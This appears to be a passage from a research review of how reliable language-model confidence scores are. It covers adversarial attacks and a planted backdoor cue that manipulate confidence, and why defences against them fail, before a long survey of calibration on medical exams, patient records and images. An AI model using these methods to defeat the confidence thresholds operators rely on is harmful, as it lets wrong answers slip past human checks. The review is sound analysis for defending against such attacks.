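Deleting the symptoms from a four-option question about a diagnosis lowers the chance of a right answer towards 25%, apart from any hints in the options. A reliable confidence score should therefore have fallen sharply, but the score started at 88% and was still above 70% without the symptoms. The model's own reasoning also had little influence on it. Replacing half of the confidence scores in the model's reasoning steps with random numbers lowered its final score by 10% to 20% at most.

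A confidence score should stay the same only when the change to the input leaves the chance of a correct answer unchanged. If that chance falls from *p* to *p*′, a reliable score should fall by about *p* − *p*′.

Confidence also fell too little to match the drop in accuracy in some tests of attacks aimed at the answer. Obadinma and Zhu used film reviews that other researchers had altered to make models misjudge whether they were positive or negative. Average confidence fell by no more than 5 points, and they conclude that the scores are generally robust to such changes. But when Llama-3-8B gave a number directly after its answer, its accuracy fell from 62% to 42% while its confidence fell from 74% to 71%, so its overconfidence rose from 12 points to 29. GPT-3.5 went from 7 points underconfident to 4 points overconfident.

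*SoundBreak* (2026) reports a more extreme case in models that take sound, video and text, using attacks that alter only the sound. On one set of questions, a combined attack succeeded 96% of the time, while the average token-probability confidence of the successful cases fell only from 0.93 to 0.85. On another set, the average changed by 0.01 or less, and with some attacks it rose slightly. An alarm triggered by low confidence would probably miss most of these errors, although averages don't show how much the scores before and after the attack overlap.

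Attacks meant to change a model's answer sometimes also lower its confidence score. In *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025), an attacker intercepts and alters a user's prompt before it reaches the model. Answers that the attack had made wrong had higher uncertainty, measured from token probabilities, than answers that stayed right. Classifiers could use this difference to help detect successful attacks. The tests included GPT-4o-mini and several small open models. The attacks were designed only to change the answer, so the difference might disappear if an attacker also tried to keep uncertainty low.

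Obadinma and Zhu also claim that attacks weaken the link between verbalised and token-probability confidence, but the evidence for this is thin. For Llama-3-8B, the correlation between the two was already between −0.52 and 0.31 before the attacks. It fell in 7 of the 12 comparisons and rose in 5, which could easily happen by chance.

### Raising confidence in wrong answers

Obadinma and Zhu did not search for text that raises confidence. They expected such attacks to have less room to raise the scores because the models were already so confident. That is true of the average score, but an attacker could defeat a confidence threshold without changing the average much, by raising only the scores of wrong answers that fall below the threshold.

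Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked models that answer questions about images. They made small changes to the images that raised confidence in wrong answers and lowered it in right ones. The changes had to leave the model's answer identical, character for character. They tested four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, including InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, on three question sets. The attacker needed full access to the model's internals.

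The researchers attacked seven kinds of confidence score, including token probabilities and a version of P(IK). Before the attack, the median AUROC for each model and question set was between 0.72 and 0.83. Afterwards it was 0.09 or lower, which is worse than random scores would give and means that wrong answers nearly always had higher scores than right ones.

These figures describe the worst case, because they assume an attacker who knows which answers are right. An attacker without that knowledge can lower the high scores and raise the low ones. Because high scores usually belong to right answers, this also tends to reverse the order. Exactly reversing the order of all the scores would turn an AUROC of 0.78 into 0.22. In the experiment, this attack brought AUROC down to between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two kinds of score on which it could be tested fairly.

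The attack succeeds partly because many right and wrong answers have identical text. If a model answers "yes" to two questions and is right only once, nothing in the two answers distinguishes them, and the score has to do all the work. Khanmohammadi and colleagues split AUROC after the attack accordingly:

$$A = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different}}$$

Here *w* is the share of pairs (one right answer and one wrong) in which both answers have the same text. *A*<sub>same</sub> and *A*<sub>different</sub> are the AUROCs for pairs with the same text and pairs with different text. Of the 84 combinations of score, model and question set, only one kept an overall AUROC above 0.5 when the attacker knew the right answers. In that case *w* was 0.525, *A*<sub>same</sub> was 0.567 and *A*<sub>different</sub> was 0.467. The overall AUROC was therefore 0.525 × 0.567 + 0.475 × 0.467 = 0.52, barely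 better than guessing.

Much of the confidence signal can change while the model's behaviour stays almost the same. The researchers tested whether the attack works by making the model less sure of its answer without changing the text. They limited how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens could move, and the attack still kept, on average, 62% of its effect on one kind of score and 69% on another.

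They also simulated an operator who uses a confidence threshold to decide which answers to accept. They set the threshold so that 10% of wrong answers passed before the attack, then kept it fixed during the attack. In the worst case, 84.8% of the wrong answers that the threshold had stopped got through, so about 86 out of 100 wrong answers would pass instead of 10. When the attack targeted the operator's score directly, the answers that passed were less accurate than the full set of answers for every model and question set, so the operator would have done better to accept every answer.

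These results don't show that someone can do the same to a text-only chatbot. An attacker can adjust an image's pixels in tiny steps, but can only change text by replacing one word or character with another. The main results also leave out verbalised confidence. Longer answers gave some protection. With answers of roughly 25 to 100 tokens, internal probes stayed above chance on two of the four models, although token-probability confidence failed on all four. The researchers could not explain why the models differed.

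### A hidden cue in the model

An attacker who can retrain a model doesn't need to search for a new attack for every question. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, trained models to lower their token-probability confidence whenever a prompt contained a hidden cue. The cue could be a short inserted text, a slight change in the prompt's wording, or a change of style. Without the cue, the models behaved normally. This kind of tampering, known as a backdoor, threatens operators who download a model that someone else has adapted.

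The researchers used 2,000 general multiple-choice questions and put the cue into half of the training examples. They trained the model to respond to the cue by spreading its probability almost evenly over the options while keeping its original answer slightly ahead. Accuracy therefore stayed about the same with and without the cue, so an operator who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

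The simplest cue succeeded on 100% of general test questions for Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and on 97.2% for Yi-34B. These questions came from a task that the researchers had not used for the tampering. On questions from the US medical licensing examination, which have four options instead of six, the success rate was again high for three of the models but only 57.2% for Mistral-7B.

These rates count how often uncertainty rose and ignore how much. Zeng and colleagues measured uncertainty as entropy:

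$$H = -\sum_r p_r \log p_r$$

where *p*<sub>r</sub> is the probability of option *r*. The table shows three invented cases with four options.

| Probability of the chosen option | Probability of each other option | Entropy | Counts as a success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 (no cue) | 0.010 | 0.17 | (starting point) |
| 0.96 | 0.013 | 0.21 | yes |
| 0.28 | 0.240 | 1.38 | yes |

The change in the second row would make no difference at most thresholds, while the change in the third would make a confident answer look like a guess. The researchers also measured how many answer options must be included to be reasonably sure that the right one is among them, and counted an attack as successful if that number rose by at least one. They reported the lower of the two success rates, which makes the 100% results more convincing than if they had used entropy alone.

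Mistral-7B's 57.2% on medical questions is much weaker evidence. Even if the cue had no effect, random fluctuation would raise entropy on about half of the questions. The number of options would increase by chance less often, so the figure shows neither that the attack failed nor that it did much harm.

The training pulls the probabilities towards a pattern that the attacker chooses, and Zeng and colleagues tested only an even spread. An attacker could in principle choose near-certainty instead, which would be worse for an operator who relies on low scores to catch errors. The tests also covered only token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, so they do not show whether the cue would change a confidence score that the model writes out.

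### Why the defences failed

Many defences against hostile prompts rewrite the prompt to try to disrupt whatever the attacker put into it. Obadinma and Zhu tested two of these on Llama-3-8B against the optimised sentences. One paraphrased the prompt, and the other, SmoothLLM, made random changes to it. Both changed the confidence score even when there was no attack. SmoothLLM changed it on 72% to 100% of clean prompts, depending on the question set and the way of asking.

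Paraphrasing sometimes did more damage than the attack. When Llama-3-8B gave its confidence directly after answering medical questions, the optimised sentences alone lowered its average confidence by less than 1 point. After paraphrasing, the average for prompts containing those sentences was 34.5 points below the original. Researchers developed these defences to stop models from producing harmful content, where the outcome is whether the model refuses. A confidence score can change with any rewording, so a defence that rewrites the prompt can itself change the score.

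Two filters were no more successful. One was designed to flag text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the other was a general tool for detecting unsafe prompts. They usually let through most of the prompts that had lowered confidence, probably because the optimised sentences read like ordinary English. Neither asking for confidence in a separate message nor replacing the number with a seven-point scale from "completely certain" to "very uncertain" helped much.

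Hidden cues are hard to remove for a different reason. Further training on clean questions does little to change the model's response to the cue, because those questions don't contain it. Zeng and colleagues tried three defences on Mistral-7B, where the attack had succeeded on 100% of questions. Further training on 2,000 clean questions left the success rate at 100%. Deleting improbable words from the prompt reduced it only to 98%, and removing the 20% of the model's parameters that were closest to zero reduced it to 76.8%.

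For image attacks, Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained new confidence probes to resist the changes, but making the probes more robust also made them less informative. For Gemma 3 on one question set, a lightly protected probe had an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. The most robust version reached 0.385 under attack, but its AUROC on clean images dropped to 0.629. A probe can't change the internal values it reads, so it can resist the attack only by ignoring the values that the attacker can change, which also contain much of the useful information. Retraining the whole model might avoid this trade-off, but the researchers did not test it.

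A more successful defense used a second, independently trained model, which took the image, question and answer as input and predicted whether the answer was right. How well this defense worked depended on how much access the attacker had to the second model.

| Attacker's access to the second model | Its average AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| None (attack aimed at the first model) | 0.571 |
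| Can see whether it accepts an answer | 0.601 |
| Can see its scores | 0.480 |
| Full access to its internals | 0.287 |

An operator could therefore gain some protection by using a separate model and keeping its scores private. The protection is modest, since even without an attack the second model ranked the wrong answer higher in about a third of pairs. When the operator's own server recompressed each image, the range over which an attacker could move the score shrank by between a quarter and two thirds.

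## Confidence scores on medical examination questions

Most studies of language models' confidence in medicine use medical examination questions, because thousands of them are available with official answers. Nobody tries to distort the confidence scores in these studies.

### Calibration by specialty

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a public collection of more than 194,000 questions from Indian medical examinations. They drew 100 questions at random from each of 20 specialties. Each model chose and explained an answer. In a second prompt, the researchers repeated the question with that answer and asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain"). The table gives averages over the specialties.

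| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Spread of ECE across specialties (standard deviation) | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.019 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.030 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.038 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.040 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.034 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.063 | 0.98 |

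The last column is an upper limit on a model's average confidence. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, and its limit of 1.00 is consistent with near-certain confidence scores on almost every question. Claude's lead over GPT-5 is too small to be meaningful. Boie and colleagues conclude that larger models are better calibrated, but within the GPT-5 family only the largest model is clearly better calibrated than the others. GPT-5-nano was four points less accurate than GPT-5-mini but had nearly the same ECE.

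Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Part of this threefold difference is noise, because small samples inflate ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 60 answers at 0.95, 30 at 0.85 and 10 at 0.65. Its accuracy is 89%, about the same as that of the models here. On sets of 100 questions, its ECE would average about 0.041, the same as the figure for skin diseases. Its ECE would also vary from set to set with a standard deviation of about 0.018, close to the 0.019 by which Claude's varied across specialties. Claude's results are therefore no evidence that its calibration depends on the specialty. GPT-4o's spread of 0.063 is too large to be due to chance. Averaging over the six models removes less noise than it would if their errors were independent, because they all answered the same questions and probably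 missed many of the same ones.

The 0.141 for social and preventive medicine is also well above what chance would produce. The models were systematically overconfident in this specialty, and their accuracy was lowest there. A model that states about 95% confidence in every subject will look worst calibrated wherever it makes the most mistakes, so the difference may be due more to gaps in the models' knowledge than to how they assess their own answers. Boie and colleagues suggest that some official answers in this field are debatable. They did not control for the difficulty or style of the questions, so the cause is still uncertain.

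They also write that an ECE of 0.10 translates into confidently wrong recommendations in at least one decision in ten, but ECE doesn't measure how often a model is confidently wrong. A model that always states 70% confidence and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.10 and makes no confident errors. If it instead stated 90% and was right 90% of the time, its ECE would be zero, yet one answer in ten would be confidently wrong. GPT-5 got 8.9% of the questions wrong, so at most 8.9% of its answers were confident errors. "One in ten" is probably about right for Gemini 2.5, but only because it got 9.6% of the questions wrong and nearly always stated high confidence.

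Boie and colleagues recommend sending an answer to a person when confidence falls below a limit. For this to work, wrong answers must get lower scores than right ones, and a low ECE doesn't show that they do. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* (2026) found no sign of this difference. The correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was −0.09 for ChatGPT-5, −0.08 for GPT-4o and −0.07 for Gemini 2.5, and none of these differs significantly from zero. The reported significance levels imply only about 100 questions per model, of which the best models got few wrong, so the test could easily have missed a weak positive relationship, though it should have detected a strong one. These results are compatible with GPT-5's good ECE on MedMCQA, because ECE doesn't measure how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

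### Dividing confidence among the options

Language models are often, but not always, overconfident on medical tests. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to divide 100 percentage points among the four options of each question. The 1,965 questions covered internal medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, psychiatry, paediatrics and surgery. They consisted of 655 questions from 2023 licensing examinations, each in its original wording and in two paraphrases by GPT-4, so they provide little more information than the originals alone. Six of the models are listed below, from least to most confident.

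| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 57.3% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 69.7% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | 74.4% | 76.4% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Gemini | 59.1% | 86.5% | 87.2% | 85.5% |

Seven of the 12 models had confidence scores 18 to 34 points above their accuracy. The other five were not overconfident, and one of them, GPT-4o, was underconfident by almost 11 points. Less accurate models tended to be more confident in their right answers, with a correlation of −0.40.

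For all 12 models, confidence barely differed between right and wrong answers. The paper gives the largest difference as 5.4 points, for GPT-4o, but its table shows 5.9 for Llama-3-70B. If GPT-4o's scores followed bell curves with the spread the paper reports, a gap of 5.4 points would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.60.

GPT-4o's low confidence probably comes from the format. When another study asked it for a single number from 0 to 100 on US examination questions, its typical rating was at least 90. A model has to consider the other options when it must give them points, but it can ignore them when it only rates its own choice. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which covers questions about medical images, is consistent with this explanation. No prompting strategy consistently improved calibration, except prompts for verbalised confidence that asked for several candidate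 answers with a probability for each. Asking the model to reason step by step hardly helped.

### Token probabilities and repeated answers

GPT-4o's ratings of 90 or more come from *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models on 2,522 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Each model replied with a letter and a confidence rating, and the researchers also recorded the probability the model assigned to that letter. Seven of the nine models are shown here.

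| Model | AUROC, verbalised confidence | AUROC, probability of the letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2-27B | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Out of 1,000 such questions, GPT-4o would answer about 890 correctly. An operator using the best threshold for verbalised confidence would accept 616 answers, 29 of them wrong, compared with 717 answers, 14 of them wrong, using the best threshold for token probability. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Bentegeac and colleagues chose each threshold on the same questions they used to test it. The threshold for GPT-4o's token probability also rounds to 100%, so whether an answer is accepted depends on tiny differences near certainty.

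Token probabilities were still overconfident. GPT-4o's Brier score was 0.09 with token probabilities and 0.10 with verbalised confidence, while assigning 89% confidence to every answer would score 0.098. The token probabilities ranked the answers well, but they needed recalibrating before anyone could read them as the chance that an answer was correct.

Token probabilities kept their advantage on questions from India, Taiwan, mainland China and France. The advantage shrank for small models on the mainland Chinese examination, where the AUROC of token probabilities was 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini, compared with 0.71 on the US questions, and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8B, compared with 0.73. Bentegeac and colleagues think these models had little Chinese text in their training data. If so, this is one of the few results in medicine that bear directly on unfamiliar input, and token probabilities, the better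 of the two scores, lost most of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones there.

All nine models date from 2024 or earlier. Claude and Gemini are missing because their interfaces did not return token probabilities at the time. The method suits models that answer with a letter straight away. When a model reasons in writing first, that reasoning usually determines the letter, so the letter's probability may be close to 1 even if the reasoning is unsound.

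Repeated sampling does not require token probabilities. In *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, Hanss, Sarma and colleagues (2025) put 150 questions from a psychiatry revision book to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, ten times each. In a separate prompt, they showed the model the question and its options and asked it to estimate, before answering, how likely it was to answer well.

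| Model | Accuracy | Correlation of accuracy with consistency | Correlation of accuracy with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 0.59 | −0.08 |

The paper's summary describes GPT-3.5's correlation of 0.21 as inverse, but the paper's table shows a positive one. GPT-4 gave the same answer all ten times to 90% of the questions it got right and 25% of those it got wrong. It therefore gave a consistent answer to roughly 119 questions, about 6 of them wrong, and varying answers to the other 31, about 18 of them wrong. Someone who checked only those 31 would find three quarters of the errors.

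The stated scores were uninformative in two ways. GPT-4o rated itself above 70 on every question. GPT-4 rated itself below 20 on about two thirds of the questions, whether or not it answered correctly, which suggests that it misinterpreted the scale or the request. Because the rating came before the answer, it could not reflect uncertainty about a particular choice, and the low correlations don't show how well a rating given after the answer would have worked. The ten answers behind the consistency figures are not independent samples, because Hanss and colleagues listed the model's earlier answers in the prompt on every attempt after the first, to provoke it to change its answer.

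### Free-text answers

Examination questions offer four or five options, but a doctor who asks for a diagnosis usually wants an answer in words. Such an answer isn't contained in a single token, and grading it takes some judgement. With GPT-4 and other models of 2023 and 2024, agreement among sampled answers was usually the best available confidence score on open-ended cases. Nearly every kind of score separated right answers from wrong ones better for diagnosis than for treatment. This may be because several treatments can be partly right when only one counts as correct.

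A newer test gave a similar ranking. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (2026) ran diagnostic software built on the open model GLM-4.5-Air on 551 cases. Agreement among repeated diagnoses had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.747 for a score based on the probability of the generated text, a difference far larger than chance would explain.

Agreement between a model's repeated answers is a poor measure of confidence when the model makes the same mistake every time. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) used questions meant to expose such mistakes, in which a model follows a familiar pattern when the case calls for something else. The researchers measured confidence by repeated sampling because earlier medical work had found it better than other methods. The best models tested, including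 o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were still overconfident and answered few questions correctly, and smaller models did worse. Unusual patients may well cause this sort of error, so the high AUROCs on ordinary cases don't reliably show how well agreement works on unusual ones.

Changing the prompt also changes confidence scores computed from a model's own estimates. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* (2026), models read descriptions of epileptic seizures and estimated how likely each part of the brain was to be the source. The confidence score was high when the estimates strongly favoured one region. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised average confidence by about 14%, and examples with a specialist's reasoning raised it by 21%. According to the paper, high confidence still did not guarantee a correct location.

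The results are least encouraging for answers written for patients. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of at most 0.124 between models' ratings of their own certainty and the accuracy of their answers to radiology questions. The models expressed high confidence in 88% of the answers that received the worst accuracy grade. The share was 100% for Grok, 94% for GPT-4o mini and 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

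*A Study of Calibration as a Measurement of Trustworthiness* (2025) tested nine models on 13 sets of biomedical language tasks, such as extracting relations between terms in a text. It adapted ECE to give credit for partly correct answers. The average error was 27.3% for agreement among samples, 42.0% for verbalised confidence and 44.2% for a hybrid score. Relabelling the scores brought the best result for each set down to between 0.1% and 4.1%, but a low ECE after relabelling is not evidence of good discrimination. Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in the subject. *Can AI Grade Its Own Work?* (2025), by de Oliveira, Hwang and Nanavati, promotes a toolkit from the company IQVIA that attaches "trustworthiness scores" to model outputs. Researchers at hospitals and universities have also found that agreement does better than verbalised confidence, so that ranking doesn't depend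 on this study.

### Medical images

Models that do well on written questions make many more mistakes with images. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and three other models on 94 multiple-choice ultrasound cases. According to a correction by Han and colleagues, GPT-5 got 64 of them right (68%) by majority vote over five answers. It scored 91% on the written questions of MedMCQA. Calibration must get worse unless confidence falls by as much as accuracy.

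In several tests, confidence did not fall nearly enough. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Gemini on finding signs of a blocked heart artery in electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity).

| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 75.1% | 72.7% | 0.230 |
| Gemini | 93.9% | 92.7% | 0.400 |

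Gemini's Brier score of 0.40 was worse than the 0.25 it would have had by stating 50% every time. With confidence scores this high, this implies that Gemini was right only a little more than half of the time. Both models were more confident when they were right, by a statistically significant one or two points, but a gap that small is of no use to a doctor looking at a single recording.

Older models did no better on X-rays of children's wrists in *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (2026). Gemini 1.5 Pro stated a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. GPT-4o was more confident when wrong (65.4 on average) than when right (56.1), apparently because it used high numbers to mean "fracture" and low ones to mean "no fracture". The researchers combined each model's answer and confidence into a single score for how likely a fracture was, which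 had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.52 for all three models, so their readings were about as good as guesses.

A model's confidence in its answer about an image can also depend on the accompanying text. A model asked whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia might answer "yes, 90%" mainly because such questions are often about patients with pneumonia. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained two small models, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, to reduce this effect. They presented questions with and without the image, and with the text intact or damaged, to measure how much the models relied on each. The training then penalized badly calibrated confidence and rewarded a match between image and text. Other training terms kept confidence away from the extremes and preserved the models' ability to answer. On three sets of medical image questions, calibration error fell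 by at least 60% and discrimination improved by at least 26%, with no loss of accuracy.

That is a larger gain than prompting alone has produced. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, repeated sampling was better calibrated than verbalised confidence for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but it required more computing. Judging by confidence training in other subjects, the kind of training that Senoglu and colleagues used would probably be somewhat less effective with another hospital's scanners and patients.

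### Records of real patients

Gao, Myers and colleagues (*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, 2025) used the records of 660 patients at a large US medical centre instead of examination questions. Doctors had reviewed each chart for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), arrhythmia (an irregular heartbeat) and congestive heart failure. The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into text and asked Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B how likely each condition was. They also computed a score from the probabilities the models gave to the tokens "yes" and "no".

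These scores give the probability that a patient has a disease, not that an answer is right, so AUROC here is the chance that a patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it. It averaged 0.51 for verbalised scores and 0.50 for token probabilities, about the same as guessing. The table shows ECE for Llama 3 and, for comparison, a conventional classifier trained on the patients' records.

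| Score | Sepsis (43% of patients) | Arrhythmia (16%) | Heart failure (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Verbalised | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Verbalised, with the patient's sex in the prompt | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Conventional classifier | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The token-probability score always lay between 0.323 and 0.337, whatever the patient's condition. It looks well calibrated for sepsis only because the proportion of patients in this group with sepsis was near that range. Adding the patient's sex to the prompt cut the ECE of the verbalised scores for heart failure from 0.77 to 0.01, lower than the trained classifier's. The AUROC was near 0.5, so Llama 3 had most likely switched from giving nearly every patient a high score to giving nearly every patient a low one. The prompt template described every patient as "getting worse", which may have contributed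 to the high scores.

Bentegeac and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for token probabilities in Llama 3.1-70B, a close relative of the model that scored 0.50 in Gao's study. The two tasks have little in common. An examination question describes a typical case in words, and the model has to recognise it. Gao's prompt contained about 30 measurements with no account of what brought the patient to hospital, and the models could not identify which patients were ill. The conventional classifier could, but it had been trained on other patients from the same group, an advantage the language models lacked. When the researchers trained a similar classifier on the language models' internal values, it performed almost as well as the conventional one for sepsis. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because those values also encode the measurements in the prompt.

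Doctors also find it hard to estimate the probability of disease. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023) compared a language model with 553 clinicians on five written cases. For a patient with possible pneumonia, the evidence supported a probability of 25% to 42% before any test. The median estimate was 72% for the model and 80% for the clinicians. After a positive test, the evidence supported 46% to 65%, but both estimates were 95%. The model could have learned to overestimate from doctors' writing, although one case can't establish that.

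Models also do poorly on written notes, which contain more context than a list of measurements. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (2025), models without further training correctly diagnosed about 20% to 22% of cases from MIMIC, a collection of real hospital records. Some notes did not contain enough evidence for a firm diagnosis, and the best of these models recognised this with an accuracy of only 5.7%. Further training raised that accuracy to between 59% and 66%. Models can apparently learn to notice missing evidence, but high marks in licensing examinations do not indicate that they already do.

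### What examination questions leave out

The public question sets have been online for years, so current models have probably seen many of the questions, perhaps with the answers. Hanss and colleagues used a revision book that went online in March 2020, before OpenAI trained any of the three models they tested, and they acknowledge that the models may have memorised answers. But they also cite evidence that models mostly memorise text that recurs in the training data, and specialised psychiatry questions may not recur. The paraphrases in Omar's study make word-for-word recall harder but keep the same facts and answer options.

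Memorised questions can make a model's confidence scores look better calibrated than they are. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in every answer. It saw 60% of the test questions in training and gets 98% of those right, but only 75% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 88.8% and its ECE is 0.06, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5's figures on MedMCQA. For patients unlike anything in its training data, its accuracy would be 75% and its ECE 0.20. These figures are invented, and no one can say how well they match a real model because developers don't disclose what they train on. A model that had memorised no questions could also have an ECE of 0.06.

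New questions would solve only part of this problem. Examination writers choose cases with one best answer, include the facts needed to find it and usually leave out the rest. The list of options also helps, because it always contains the right answer. A real patient may have two illnesses, a missing test result or a medication list that contradicts the referral letter, and sometimes the right response is that nobody can tell yet. *Large language models in healthcare* (2026), a review of published studies, makes the same criticism of examination scores. It also reports that only a minority of studies measure calibration, and that those studies often find overconfidence in wrong answers, particularly in specialties with few resources.

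Even a perfect examination would have the wrong mix of cases for any particular clinic. Examiners include rare diseases because students should know them, but a family doctor sees mostly common ones, and a referral centre sees patients whom other doctors could not diagnose. A clinic therefore has to grade answers about its own patients, and it may need more cases than it expects. If 6 of 300 accepted answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from just under 1% to just over 4%.

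## Medical inputs that are altered, false or hostile

Ordinary examination questions can't show whether a model notices a faulty question, because examiners remove the faulty ones. Researchers therefore alter questions and case descriptions by removing the right answer, leaving out findings, inventing a disease or adding a hostile instruction. A model that notices the problem should object or lower its confidence. Some of these studies recorded the model's confidence, but others recorded only its answer, so any conclusion about confidence scores drawn from those is an inference.

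### Questions that nobody can answer

Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) built the MetaMedQA test for their paper *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*. The model picks an option for each question and states how confident it is, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests. MetaMedQA has 1,373 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, each with four ordinary options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". One of the ordinary options is right for 1,096 questions, and "None of the above" is right for 115. For the other 162, the right choice is "I don't know or cannot answer", because the question is malformed or, in 100 cases, concerns an organ that doesn't exist.

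Two studies ran the test on newer models. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) covers GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.5. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Jev, a system that assigns probabilities to the options it receives and writes no text. Jev's developer trained it to make those probabilities match how often it is right.

| System | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC | Chose "None of the above" when right | Chose "I don't know" when right |
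|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 56.4% | 79.7% | 0.276 | 0.582 | 19.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 91.2% | 0.062 | 0.819 | 67.8% | 56.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 97.3% | 0.146 | 0.801 | 73.9% | 8.6% |
| Jev | 74.8% | 81.1% | 0.063 | 0.845 | 53.9% | 10.5% |

GPT-6 Sol answered 94.6% of the answerable questions correctly. The 162 unanswerable questions make up 12% of the test but account for 148 of the model's 237 mistakes. Most of its calibration error therefore comes from questions that an ordinary exam would not contain.

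The differences in the last column probably reflect the prompts more than the models. GPT-4.1-nano was by far the least accurate of the four, yet it chose "I don't know" three times as often as GPT-6 Sol when that was the right answer. The study of GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.5 also asked the models whether they needed more information, which may have hinted that some questions had no answer. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave no such hint. They report that in the original study by Griot and colleagues, GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 3.7% of the unanswerable questions under the basic prompt and for 44% to 52% when the prompt warned that such questions might occur.

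The scoring is also rather strict. On the 100 questions about the imaginary organ, Jev chose "None of the above" 38 times and "I don't know" 10 times. Someone who knows that the organ doesn't exist could reasonably pick either, but only "I don't know" counts as correct. Even so, Jev chose a specific medical answer on the other 52 questions.

The table is weak evidence that GPT-6 Sol is worse calibrated than GPT-5.5. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho call their results preliminary, and they ran each system only once. The models also reported confidence differently in the two studies, giving one number in the first and a probability for every option in the second.

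### Removing the right answer

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the right option in 500 MedMCQA questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The models had to choose an option and state their confidence in it.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Confidence, original | Chose "insufficient information" | Confidence, right option removed |
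|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% |

(The study also tested Llama-3-8B, but its published share of confident wrong answers is larger than its share of wrong answers.)

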